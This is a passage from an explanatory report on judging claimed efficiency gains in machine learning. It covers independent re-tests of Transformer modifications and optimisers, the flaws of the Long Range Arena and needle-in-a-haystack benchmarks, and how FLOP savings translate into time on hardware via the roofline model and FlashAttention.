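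Narang and colleagues tested whether more tuning could rescue one of the failures, the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the standard settings it reached a loss of 2.40 early in training, against 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two beat the first attempt. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap but still fell short of the baseline. This is only one case, though, and nobody did the same for the other failures.

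Errors in the reimplementation are another possible explanation. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The team concluded that many modifications don't transfer. It advised researchers to test new ones in several unrelated codebases and on varied tasks, and to report the spread across repeated runs.

### Nineteen newer modifications at two sizes

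Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the 2021 test with mostly newer modifications. Their baseline already included a gated feed-forward network and RMSNorm, two modifications that had succeeded in that test, so new ones had to improve on a stronger model. They tested 19 modifications (the 20 in their summary include the baseline). Some change how attention turns scores into weights. Others change the feed-forward network, the rescaling of vectors, or the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

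Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same hyperparameters. FLOPs per step were within 0.13% of the baseline for every modification. The main measure was average accuracy on the twelve downstream tests, which are run after pretraining.

The three baseline runs had a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Zhao and colleagues counted a modification's difference from that mean as real if it was more than two standard deviations. They then trained 12 of the modifications again at 3 billion parameters.

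| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Modifications | Change in average score (points) | Result at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | 6 | +0.4 to +0.9 | 5 still better, 1 failed to train |
| Indistinguishable | 7 | −0.2 to +0.3 | 2 tested, both better |
| Worse | 6 | −0.5 to −16.1 | 2 still worse, 2 failed to train, 2 not tested |

Six successes in 19 is too generous a count, because each of the 19 tests could have succeeded by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so each modification must be significant at 0.05/19, or 0.26%, instead of 5%. Only Softpick and HybridNorm were. Softpick sets every attention weight below the average to zero, and HybridNorm rescales vectors before the attention step but after the feed-forward step.

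The evidence for these two is weaker than the correction suggests. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, and most modifications had only one run. Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick three times, and a test that allows for the small number of runs found that chance alone would produce such a gap 0.53% of the time. This is good evidence for a single planned comparison, but with 19 comparisons the probability would have to be below 0.26%.

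HybridNorm then failed at the larger size, where training broke down with all three seeds after 2,800 to 3,500 of the planned 44,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of rescaling after the feed-forward step, which lets the numbers inside the network grow with depth. Their larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. So one of the 19 modifications passed the corrected test and trained successfully at both sizes.

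That count is stricter than a forecaster needs. Seven modifications with a positive score at 1.2 billion parameters finished training at 3 billion, and all seven still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had been within the noise at the smaller size. But their ranking changed a lot. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination rose from sixth to first. Results at 1.2 billion parameters were a decent guide to whether a change helps but a poor one to which helps most.

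All seven gains at the larger size depend on a single baseline run, so an unusually poor run would make all of them look better than they are. Six of the seven were about twice as large as at the smaller size or more, which could mean that the gains grow with scale or that the baseline run was poor by chance. A gain of 0.9 points is more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size, so chance probably isn't the full explanation, but nobody has measured the noise at 3 billion parameters.

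Zhao and colleagues don't convert their scores into compute, but their baseline results allow a rough conversion. Scaling the baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters took about 2.5× the compute and raised its score by 1.6 points. At that rate, Softpick's 0.9-point gain at the smaller size is equivalent to about 1.7× the compute. This overstates Softpick's advantage, because the larger baseline was trained on no more text than the smaller one, and a better use of the extra compute would probably have raised its score further. Softpick's loss was only 0.008 lower than the baseline's, about half the difference between the two baseline runs on different chips.

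### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention had the worst result in the test. Its loss was only about 2% higher than the baseline's (2.547 against 2.489), but its average score was 32.2%, compared with 48.3% for the baseline.

Full attention computes its weights with softmax, which can put nearly all the weight on a single token. Sigmoid attention rates each token separately on a scale from 0 to 1. The version Zhao and colleagues trained then divides each rating by the number of tokens in the text. With 1,024 tokens, no token can have a weight above 0.1%, so the model has great difficulty copying information from one place.

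One of the twelve tests, LAMBADA, requires the model to supply the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something mentioned much earlier. The baseline got 42% right and sigmoid attention almost none. Most words in ordinary text can be predicted from the preceding few words and general knowledge. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it may not change much even when a model loses an entire ability.

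This explanation is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues report that the other eleven tests each lost 3 to 8 points. Together with LAMBADA, those losses would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. Some of the drop may also be specific to this implementation, because dividing by text length is a design choice.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a ranking by loss would have placed sigmoid attention near the baseline. That is doubtful, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the same assumption as before about the irreducible loss, the gap of 0.058 is about 10% of the removable loss, so the baseline could have matched sigmoid attention with roughly 35% to 55% of the compute. A forecaster who converted the loss into a compute-equivalent gain would have rejected the method, but would have badly underestimated how much it hurt the score, since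 2.5× the compute changed the baseline's score by only 1.6 points.

Ranking the failures by loss also gave the wrong order. SSMax, which adds a learned scale to softmax, had a slightly higher loss than sigmoid attention but dropped only 6 points. Attention residuals had a loss 13% above the baseline's and also dropped 6 points. For changes to attention, forecasters should therefore ask for downstream results as well as the loss.

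### What a shared recipe can't test

Most of the Tencent test's limits come from the choices that made it fair. Zhao and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters, one English-language dataset and texts of only 1,024 tokens, so the test could not show the benefits of a method designed for long texts. They chose the 19 modifications by hand to cover the main parts of the Transformer, and the share that helped might differ in another selection.

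One objection is that a new method may need its own training settings. A learning rate that suits the baseline may be too high for a modified model, and a laboratory that adopted the method would adjust it. Some methods may also need a larger model. For example, hyper-connections and attention residuals, two ways of passing information between layers, did badly here, but their developers report gains in much larger models. The test of hyper-connections was also not quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues left out part of the original mechanism.

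Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method separately would bring back the problem they wanted to remove, because nobody can guarantee that each method gets equal effort. They add that the modifications that did transfer did so under the shared recipe. They limit their conclusion to models of 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. Narang and colleagues went further, arguing that a truly useful improvement shouldn't depend much on hyperparameters.

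That reply is reasonable for a researcher choosing among methods, but less so for a forecaster, who needs to know what a large laboratory can get out of a method after weeks of tuning. A shared recipe probably underestimates this. But the laboratory will have tuned its baseline just as hard, and the Tencent baseline was not especially well tuned. Its recipe lowers the learning rate to 10% of the peak, which Semenov and colleagues found clearly worse than lowering it to 1%. A better recipe might have erased some of the six small gains, although it would presumably have helped the modified models too.

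### Optimisers and training shortcuts

Developers of optimisers make the same kind of claim as developers of architectures, and the evidence on re-testing is better. Wen and colleagues list ten optimisers whose developers claim speedups over AdamW, eight of 2×, one of 1.4× and one of 3×. An earlier example is LAMB, whose developers reported in 2019 that it beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when the model processes very many examples per step. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that Adam, once retuned, reached a loss of 1.277, lower than LAMB's 1.342 in the same setting.

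Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimisers in the same way. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They tuned at several model sizes and with different amounts of text. To compute each rival's speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss and used it to estimate how much text AdamW would have needed to match the rival. With the model size fixed, this speedup is very nearly a compute-equivalent gain.

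No optimiser achieved more than a 1.4× speedup over AdamW. The best ones treat each matrix of parameters as a unit, whereas AdamW scales the step for each parameter separately. Muon, the best known of these, adjusts a matrix by about the same amount in every direction. Its speedup was about 1.3× on small models and 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it no longer improved downstream results, averaging 67.0% on ten tests against 67.2% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues note that the most accurate published claim, 1.4×, came from SOAP's developers, who had tuned their baseline separately.

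Kaddour and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion two years earlier. They re-tested six methods for faster training, including two optimisers, on BERT and T5 models with fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one chip. At 24 hours, none of the six beat the baseline on downstream tests. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, helped in short runs. On T5 it scored 38.9 after 6 hours against the baseline's 34.2, but after 24 hours it still scored 38.9 and the baseline scored 39.5. A developer who tested only the short run would have reported a real gain that disappears with a longer budget.

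Careful re-tests don't always agree. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models and found that the best optimisers were AdEMAMix and MARS, two modified versions of AdamW, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon and its relatives above MARS. Wen and colleagues suspect that the number of tokens per step explains most of the difference, because MARS has an advantage when steps use few tokens and are noisy. Even a well-run comparison gives a ranking only for the conditions tested, so forecasters should be wary of any claim that one optimiser is simply better.

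Evidence on the other side comes from *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, in which Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia compared Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token. Their runs reached about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly 35 times the largest run of Wen and colleagues, and Muon still reached a lower loss. In downstream tests of the largest model, Muon scored higher in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Its advantage was clearest with very large steps, of 50 million tokens or more, where AdamW got worse. Steps this large can be spread over more chips, so a laboratory can finish sooner, but they don't reduce the FLOPs.

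The Nvidia team derived Muon's learning rate from AdamW's by a formula, whereas Wen and colleagues searched for the best value for each. Even so, the Nvidia result shows that Muon's advantage had not vanished at a scale where one might have expected it to. Wen and colleagues, extrapolating their own results to 7 billion parameters, had predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW, although for an ordinary model trained on less text per parameter.

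Researchers also disagree about whether Muon's lower loss is useful after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters and found that Muon always gave lower pretraining loss. But beyond a certain amount of pretraining text, the AdamW models learned new tasks better and forgot less. On a mathematics dataset, this reversal occurred at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. If the trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for any large model. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports the opposite result for models of 1.2 billion parameters. After pretraining on about 160 tokens per parameter and then fine-tuning, the best Muon-pretrained models scored higher on all four tests, for example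 33.8% against 27.8% on school mathematics problems. The results may differ because the first group measured loss and the second measured test scores.

A comparison can be misleading when one method needs more tuning than the other. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW on four small tasks, then calculated how far short of the best result someone would fall by trying only a few configurations at random. With one try, the expected shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten tries, it was under 1% for both. A quick re-test with borrowed settings will therefore tend to make Muon look worse than it is, while a developer who tunes Muon thoroughly and AdamW hardly at all will make Muon look better than it is.

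### Base rates

These re-tests give a forecaster a starting point for a new claim, before looking at its details.

| Kind of claim | Re-tested by | How many helped | Size of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Transformer, 223 million parameters | Narang and colleagues | about 5 of more than 40 | not converted to compute |
| Modified Transformer, 1.2 billion parameters | Zhao and colleagues | 6 of 19, or 2 after correction | at most about 1.7× |
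| New optimiser, claimed speedup 1.4× to 2× | Wen and colleagues | most, slightly | up to 1.4× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Training shortcut or optimiser, 24 hours on one chip | Kaddour and colleagues | 0 of 6 | none |

A modification that only its inventors have tested has between about a one in eight and a one in three chance of producing a measurable gain in someone else's codebase. The lower figure fits claims that rest on single runs and one model size. The modification also has about a one in three chance of doing harm under a standard recipe, but a laboratory would notice the harm and drop the modification, so a forecast can count it as 1×, or no gain.

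Once a modification has beaten the baseline in an independent test, its gain is much more likely to hold up. All seven candidates that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline. However, this evidence covers only a 2.5-fold increase in compute, and one of the two modifications that did best at the smaller size failed to train at the larger one.

The size of the gain needs its own discount. A convenient but non-standard measure is the surviving share, which is the logarithm of the realised gain divided by the logarithm of the claimed gain. If a claimed 2× gain turns out to be 1.4×, the surviving share is 49%, and if it turns out to be 1.1×, the share is 14%. For optimisers, then, a surviving share of 10% to 50% is a fair first guess for models of around a billion parameters. If effective compute grows 5× a year, a 2× gain would bring a threshold forward by about five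 months, and a 1.1× gain by about three weeks.

None of these base rates fits the large savings that developers claim for efficient attention. Zhao and colleagues left out linear attention and state space models, and every modification they tested used the same FLOPs as the baseline and aimed at better quality. A method like Subquadratic's instead removes most of the FLOPs for attention and aims to keep the quality the same, so the main risk is a loss of ability that the developer's benchmark doesn't detect. Sigmoid attention is a closer guide to that risk than the average result in the table.

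## Checking the benchmark: the Long Range Arena

Researchers have long worried that efficient attention might make a model lose some ability without anyone noticing, so in 2020 they built a shared benchmark, the Long Range Arena (LRA), to check. It became the standard test for models that process long inputs, and state space models soon led plain Transformers on it by about 30 points. That lead did not carry over to language modelling, for reasons that apply to many of the benchmarks developers cite today.

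### Six tasks and one recipe

By 2020 there were many cheaper variants of the Transformer, and their developers had tested them on different tasks, so nobody could compare them. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, put together six tasks, in each of which the model reads a long input and picks one of a few answers:

- ListOps: work out a nested expression, such as the maximum of a list that contains the median of another list (up to 2,000 symbols).
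- Text: decide from its individual characters whether a film review is positive (up to 4,000).
- Retrieval: decide whether one scientific paper cites another (4,000 characters of each).
- Image: name the object in a small grey picture, fed in as a single line of 1,024 pixels.
- Pathfinder: decide whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture of the same size.
- Path-X: the same puzzle with 16,384 pixels.

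The text inputs are long only because the model reads them character by character. An ordinary language model would read 4,000 characters as about 1,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token.

Every model started from random parameters and learned only from the labelled examples, with no pretraining. Tay and colleagues had two good reasons for this rule. Earlier papers had mixed up the benefits of an architecture with those of pretraining, and pretraining was too expensive for many research groups. They also kept settings such as the number of layers the same for all models.

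Long Range Arena compared full attention with ten efficient variants, including a simple baseline in which tokens attend only to their neighbours. Averaged over five tasks, full attention scored 54.4%, while the variants ranged from 46% to 55.0%, the score of BigBird, a form of sparse attention. No model did better than guessing on Path-X. The fastest variant ran 5.7 times as fast as full attention on inputs of 4,000 characters. Taken at face value, these results meant that a developer could drop full attention and lose very little.

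Tay and colleagues warned against reading the table this way, writing that the results were "not meant to be a final authoritative document" on which variant was best, because thorough tuning of each model might change the order. Their appendix gives a stronger reason for caution. On the Image task, one variant classified 97% of its training pictures correctly but only 39% of new ones. Replacing the Transformer's input layer with a small convolution, which combines each pixel with its immediate neighbours, raised its score from 42% to 75%. That gain, from a change the rules did not allow, was far larger than the 6-point gap between the best and worst models on the task.

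### S4's lead

A year later a state space model called S4 beat every earlier score. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, used the update rule described earlier, h_t = P·h_(t−1) + Q·x_t, and a third matrix, R, to compute the output from the state. Applying the rule repeatedly turns the output into a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

output_t = Σ_k K_k · x_(t−k), with K_k = R·P^k·Q

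This sum is a convolution, and the list of weights K is its kernel. The weight on an input depends only on how far back the input is. In a stable model, the weights tend to shrink with distance because the powers of P shrink. S4 starts training with a P derived from a mathematical theory of how to compress a signal's history into a fixed number of values. With this P the weights shrink slowly, so distant inputs still affect the output.

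S4 averaged 80.5% on the LRA in the first version of the paper and 86.1% after later improvements. The best earlier model averaged 59.4%. S4 scored 96.4% on Path-X and ran about five times as fast as full attention on inputs of 4,096 symbols. Its successors did slightly better. For example, *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) reports an average of 87.4% for S5.

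Gu and colleagues argued from their results on images, text and speech that S4 could become a general-purpose sequence model. Later papers often cited the Transformer's poor LRA scores as a main reason to replace it. But Gu and colleagues also tested S4 directly on language by replacing the attention layers in a 247-million-parameter Transformer with S4 layers, keeping the size about the same. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the S4 model had a perplexity of 20.95, slightly worse than the Transformer's 20.51, though it was the best result at the time for a model without attention.

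Comparisons with newer state space models look similar. *MIRA* (2026) reports the losses of language models with about 145 million parameters on 512-token pieces of web text. The Transformer reached 3.400, Mamba-2 reached 3.466 and Mamba-1 reached 3.582. Assuming again that 1.9 of the loss is irreducible, the Transformer could have matched Mamba-2 with 63% to 76% of the compute, and Mamba-1 with 29% to 48%. The paper's own recurrent model did better than all three, at 3.323, but nobody except its developers has tested it. A forecaster who had treated the LRA lead as a gain in pretraining would have been wrong even about the direction of the effect, at least for small models and short texts.

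### Pretraining on the task's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, repeated the LRA comparison with one change. They first pretrained each model on the inputs from the task's own training set, which kept to the rule against outside data. They hid part of each input, such as half the pixels in an image or 15% of the characters in a text, and trained the model to fill in the gaps without labels. Then they fine-tuned it on the labels as usual.

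Pretraining raised the average score of the small Transformer that Tay and colleagues had used from 53.7% to 81.3%. Amos and colleagues then tried larger Transformers with rotary position encoding, which lets attention take account of the distance between two tokens. These averaged 74.3% without pretraining and 86.2% with it, compared with 86.1% for S4. So pretraining closed only about 12 points of the original 32-point gap with S4. The larger model and better position encoding closed the other 20 or so, which means most of the gap came from a weak baseline.

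Pretraining helped S4 little on most tasks and raised its average to 86.8%. Nearly all of its remaining lead over the Transformer came from Path-X. Full attention needed too much compute on that task, so Amos and colleagues split the 16,384 pixels into blocks of 4,096 and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours.

They also tried a harder version of the puzzle, PathX-256, with 65,536 pixels. S4's score rose from 67.8% without pretraining to 87.1% with it, about 20 points above the best earlier result. They could not run the Transformer at this length, so S4 did save compute, even though its advantage in quality had mostly disappeared.

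To check whether pretraining helped only because it took extra compute, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and used a fifth of them for pretraining. The Transformer still improved from 79.1% to 90.2% on Text and from 75.0% to 84.5% on Image. S4 gained two points on Text and got slightly worse on Image.

Pretraining did not close the gap on every test. In one, models had to recognise spoken words from 16,000 raw sound samples, processed in order without access to later samples. Pretraining raised the Transformer's accuracy from 84.6% to 86.1% and S4's from 93.6% to 95.1%, leaving S4 nine points ahead. Some of S4's advantage on continuous signals such as sound may therefore be real.

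### Why a random start rewards built-in assumptions

An architecture's built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, make some patterns easier to learn than others. S4's kernel favours patterns in which an input's influence varies smoothly with distance and nearby inputs matter most. A plain Transformer has almost no such preference and has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels or letters are related.

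The LRA gives a flexible model few examples from which to learn the regularities that S4 has built in. The Image task has 45,000 training pictures, each with one of ten labels, so the labels contain at most about 150,000 bits of information. A flexible model can memorise that many labels without learning anything general about pictures. Hiding half the pixels gives the model 512 things to predict in every picture, or 23 million in one pass through the data, and different pixels are hidden in each pass. Making these predictions teaches the model the regularities that S4 has built in.

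The S4 paper already contained a sign of this. Gu and colleagues trained versions of their model on a similar picture task with different starting values for P. Every version reached perfect accuracy on the training pictures, but accuracy on held-out pictures differed by more than 15 points. The special P made training more likely to find a solution that worked on new pictures, but it did not let the model fit anything the others could not.

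Amos and colleagues measured how much the special starting values improved accuracy with and without pretraining. They tested S4 and a simpler relative, the diagonal linear recurrent network (DLR), and averaged the results over four LRA tasks.

| Model | Random start | Special start | Random start, then pretraining | Special start, then pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 74.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
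| DLR | 55.0% | 77.3% | 80.5% | 83.4% |

Without pretraining, the special start added 8.5 points to S4 and 22 points to DLR. With pretraining, it added 1.7 and 2.9 points.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, reached a similar result without a separate pretraining stage. They trained the models on more varied examples, for instance by shuffling the operands in ListOps, where order makes no difference. On the five tasks they ran, their Transformer averaged 85.7%, against the 54.4% that Tay and colleagues had reported. A network with an unrestricted kernel averaged 86.0%, slightly more than S4, so S4's kernel restrictions had mainly helped it learn from less data.

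A large language model learns from trillions of tokens and is trained to predict nearly every one. Assumptions that mainly reduce how much data a model needs should therefore help much less there than on the LRA. They may still be valuable for problems with few labelled examples and no pretraining, but forecasts of frontier models seldom cover such problems.

### What the tasks required

The ranking also depended on which tasks the benchmark included. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani and Tay, who had led the work on the LRA, and their colleagues recalculated its 2020 ranking for different sets of tasks. BigBird came first on the full set, plain full attention came first without Pathfinder, and the Sparse Transformer came first without ListOps.

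Without ListOps, the top three models average 59.78%, 59.76% and 59.75%, and the 2020 paper gives only one score per model and task. Differences this small are almost certainly smaller than the noise, so the order of the leading models meant little on any set of tasks.

On ListOps, scores in the 2020 comparison fell into two groups, one near 17% and one near 36%. Miralles-González and colleagues found that simple guessing could explain both. The answer to a "maximum" is usually 9 and the answer to a "minimum" is usually 0. Always answering 0, or always 9, gets about 17% right, and choosing 0, 4 or 9 based on the outermost operation gets about 36%. The task therefore probably did not measure how well any of the models handled nested structure, although Tay and colleagues had suggested from the scores that some kinds of efficient attention might be worse at it.

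The benchmark was mainly meant to test long-range dependencies, where the right answer depends on relating distant parts of the input. Tay and colleagues had checked for them by measuring the average distance over which their best Transformer attended. They found large distances on every task but noted that a better model might need only shorter ones.

Miralles-González and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network that can combine each position only with its near neighbours. On Text, they used four layers that each reached three characters to either side, so no character could affect how the network processed another more than 12 characters away. The network scored 90.6%, matching the best published model, MEGA, a Transformer variant with a built-in moving average, which scored 90.4%. Recognising words and adding up the evidence from them is apparently enough to classify a film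 review.

The next table compares the best score of these short-range networks with the earlier results. The networks' range varies by task, up to 180 positions to either side.

| Task | Guessing | Transformer, 2020 | S4 | Pretrained Transformer | Short-range network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 10% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Text | 50% | 64.3% | 86.8% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Retrieval | 50% | 57.5% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
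| Image | 10% | 42.4% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Pathfinder | 50% | 71.4% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 72.3% |
| Path-X | 50% | 50% | 96.4% | 93.0% | not run |

The short-range networks outscored the 2020 Transformer on every task tested. They fell far behind S4 only on Pathfinder, where the two dots can be at opposite ends of the picture. Pathfinder, and presumably Path-X, therefore require long-range dependencies, but the two natural-language tasks, which look most relevant to a language model, do not.

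### A failed ranking

People used LRA scores on small tasks that needed little compute to predict which architecture would do well in large-scale pretraining, and the prediction failed. We can infer little from this failure about whether state space models are useful. Large developers have released hybrid language models that combine descendants of S4 with attention, and state space models have saved compute on long inputs from the start.

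The LRA would not have picked out Mamba either, the descendant of S4 that developers of language models took up. Mamba differs from S4 mainly in its content-dependent updates. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists an average of 84.0% for S4 and 66.4% for Mamba over five LRA tasks. *S7* (2024) describes another state space model with content-dependent updates, which scored only 61.5% on Path-X, where S5 scored 98.5%. The paper attributes the low score to such a model forgetting exact details, which are needed to solve a puzzle made of pixels.

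Scores on the LRA can also improve without any change in language ability. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a modified Mamba that beats many rivals on the LRA and does no worse than the original on language tasks. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *WaveSSM* (2026) reports beating S4 on four of the LRA's six tasks.

### Checking a new long-context benchmark

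The history of the LRA suggests three checks for any benchmark that a developer cites in support of a new long-context architecture.

Were the models pretrained, and in the same way? If they started from random parameters, the result mostly measures how well each architecture's built-in assumptions fit a small dataset. If their pretraining differed, the result reflects differences in training data as well as architecture.

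The best way to check whether a task requires long-range dependencies is to test a deliberately limited method on it, such as a network that can only connect nearby tokens, a keyword search, or always guessing the most common answer. If that method scores nearly as well as the new architecture, the task's long inputs are not evidence that it requires long-range dependencies.

One check is whether the ranking holds when any one task is dropped. The 2020 ranking failed this check. S4 would have passed it easily, because it beat every earlier model on all six tasks, but it would have failed the other two checks, so a consistent lead is weak evidence by itself.

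The most common long-context test today is needle-in-a-haystack retrieval, the single-fact test that Appen ran on SubQ. It does better than the LRA on the first check because developers run it on fully pretrained language models. But they usually compare finished products trained on different data, so a higher score does not show that the architecture is better. A fair comparison would train two models on the same data and change only the attention mechanism.

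On the second check, the distance is long, since the fact may be a million tokens away from the question, but the test is easy. *Visual Haystacks* (2024) describes it as "easily solvable with regex", meaning a simple program that searches for a text pattern, and treats it as a basic unit test. The model has to keep only one fact, which often stands out from the surrounding text. This favours the designs whose weaknesses a forecaster most needs to know about. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mamba does well when the key information is in one place and struggles when it is spread through the text.

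Models with full attention have a milder form of the same problem. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) tested nine language models and found that the position of a single fact affected them less than it once had, but that they were still sensitive to the distance between several relevant facts. SubQ's weaker scores on tests with several keys fit this pattern.

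The third check hardly applies to a test with one task, and a test can't rank models if most of them score near 100%. Even if a model succeeds on all 50 samples, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that looks up hundreds of facts while working on a large codebase would make many mistakes.

Harder versions of the test avoid some of these problems. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) describes benchmarks in which the model must find several facts and chain them together to reach an answer, so a keyword search alone would not be enough. Researchers already use these benchmarks on state space models. If a new attention method matches full attention on such a task, with the same pretraining and at several text lengths, a forecaster has reasonable evidence that the efficiency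 gain on long texts does not come with much loss of ability, whereas a perfect score on finding single facts rules out only the worst failures.

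## Converting saved operations into time on real hardware

Even when a new method's baseline and benchmark are sound, it can save much less time than its FLOP count suggests, because the same chip may run one calculation close to full speed and another at less than 1% of it.

### The roofline model

Moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic units often takes a chip longer than the arithmetic itself. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) gives figures for Nvidia's A100, a leading training chip at the time. Its main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The memory on the processor is about ten times as fast but holds only about 20 megabytes. A large calculation therefore has to fetch most of its data from HBM, and the arithmetic units sit idle when the data arrives too slowly.

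Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace. In the form that *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) gives, it is

speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Speed is measured in FLOPs per second. Bandwidth is the number of bytes memory can deliver per second, and operations per byte is the number of FLOPs a calculation does for each byte it moves.

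*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which proposes designing language models around the memory limits of ordinary processors, gives the example of a processor that can do 10^12 FLOPs and read 50 gigabytes a second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the processor's balance, 20 FLOPs per byte. A calculation that does fewer FLOPs per byte than this is memory-bound, meaning data arrives too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. One that does more is compute-bound.

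Suppose an old method does 10^12 FLOPs on this processor and reads 25 gigabytes, which is 40 FLOPs per byte. The arithmetic takes one second and the reading half a second. If the two overlap perfectly, as the model assumes, the job takes one second. A new method needs only a tenth of the FLOPs, but it jumps around in memory and reads 50 gigabytes, which is 2 FLOPs per byte. Its arithmetic takes 0.1 seconds, but the reading takes a full second, so the new method saves 90% of the FLOPs and no time at all. In general,

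speedup = saving in FLOPs × (speed of the new method / speed of the old method)

with both speeds in FLOPs per second. In the example, the saving is 10× and the new method runs at a tenth of the old one's speed.

The same language model can be compute-bound while reading a prompt and memory-bound while writing its answer. In the reading phase, called prefill, it processes all the tokens together in large matrix multiplications. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), prefill can approach a chip's peak speed, while decoding, which produces the answer one token at a time, does only one or two FLOPs per byte loaded from memory. The ratio is low because, for each token, the chip must load every active parameter, usually one or two bytes each, and use it for one multiplication and one addition.

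Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOPs a second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from memory, so it needs about 295 FLOPs of work per byte to reach its peak speed. A workload that does only one or two FLOPs per byte runs at less than 1% of that peak. Companies that serve models use more of the chip's capacity by processing many users' requests together, so that each loaded parameter serves several tokens.

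Pretraining resembles prefill because the model processes whole texts at once. *Compression Trinity* (2026) places pretraining firmly in the compute-bound region, where doing fewer operations saves time, and decoding in the memory-bound region, where moving fewer bytes saves time. Claimed FLOP savings are therefore more likely to save time in pretraining than in decoding, provided the new method still processes data in large, regular blocks.

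The limits also differ between chips. The A100 could do about 155 FLOPs per byte at 16 bits, roughly half the H100's figure, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. A speedup measured on one chip is therefore only a rough guide to the speedup on its successor.

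### FlashAttention and the rising baseline

In 2022, while many researchers were approximating attention to reduce its computation, Dao and colleagues kept the exact calculation and changed how the chip carried it out. The usual software computed a score for every pair of tokens, wrote the table of scores to HBM, read it back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights to HBM and read them back. The table has about a billion entries for a modest training step with 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation).

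FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast on-chip memory. It computes the scores for one block, adds the result to a running total and discards the scores. Attention weights must add up to 1 over all the tokens, and each block contains only some of them, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each query and uses them to rescale the partial result with each new block. Training uses the scores a second time, so FlashAttention recomputes them, which takes extra arithmetic but avoids storing them.

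Dao and colleagues measured both versions on an A100 for the training step described above. The standard implementation performed 66.6 billion FLOPs, moved 40.3 gigabytes of data and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention performed 75.2 billion FLOPs, 13% more, but moved only 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds, making it 5.7 times as fast. The roofline model explains most of the difference, because moving 40.3 gigabytes at the A100's bandwidth takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, about half or more of the standard implementation's running time.

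FlashAttention's speedup on whole models was smaller and depended on the software it replaced. The small version of GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with the popular Hugging Face software, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention, and reached the same perplexity each time. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. It was only 15% faster than the code that held the speed record for training BERT, an older language model.

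FlashAttention raises the number of FLOPs that a laboratory can get from its chips in a given time. It does not reduce the number of FLOPs required, so the speedup is not a compute-equivalent gain. A forecaster who estimates training compute from chip counts should therefore enter such a gain as higher utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Recording it as algorithmic progress as well would count it twice.

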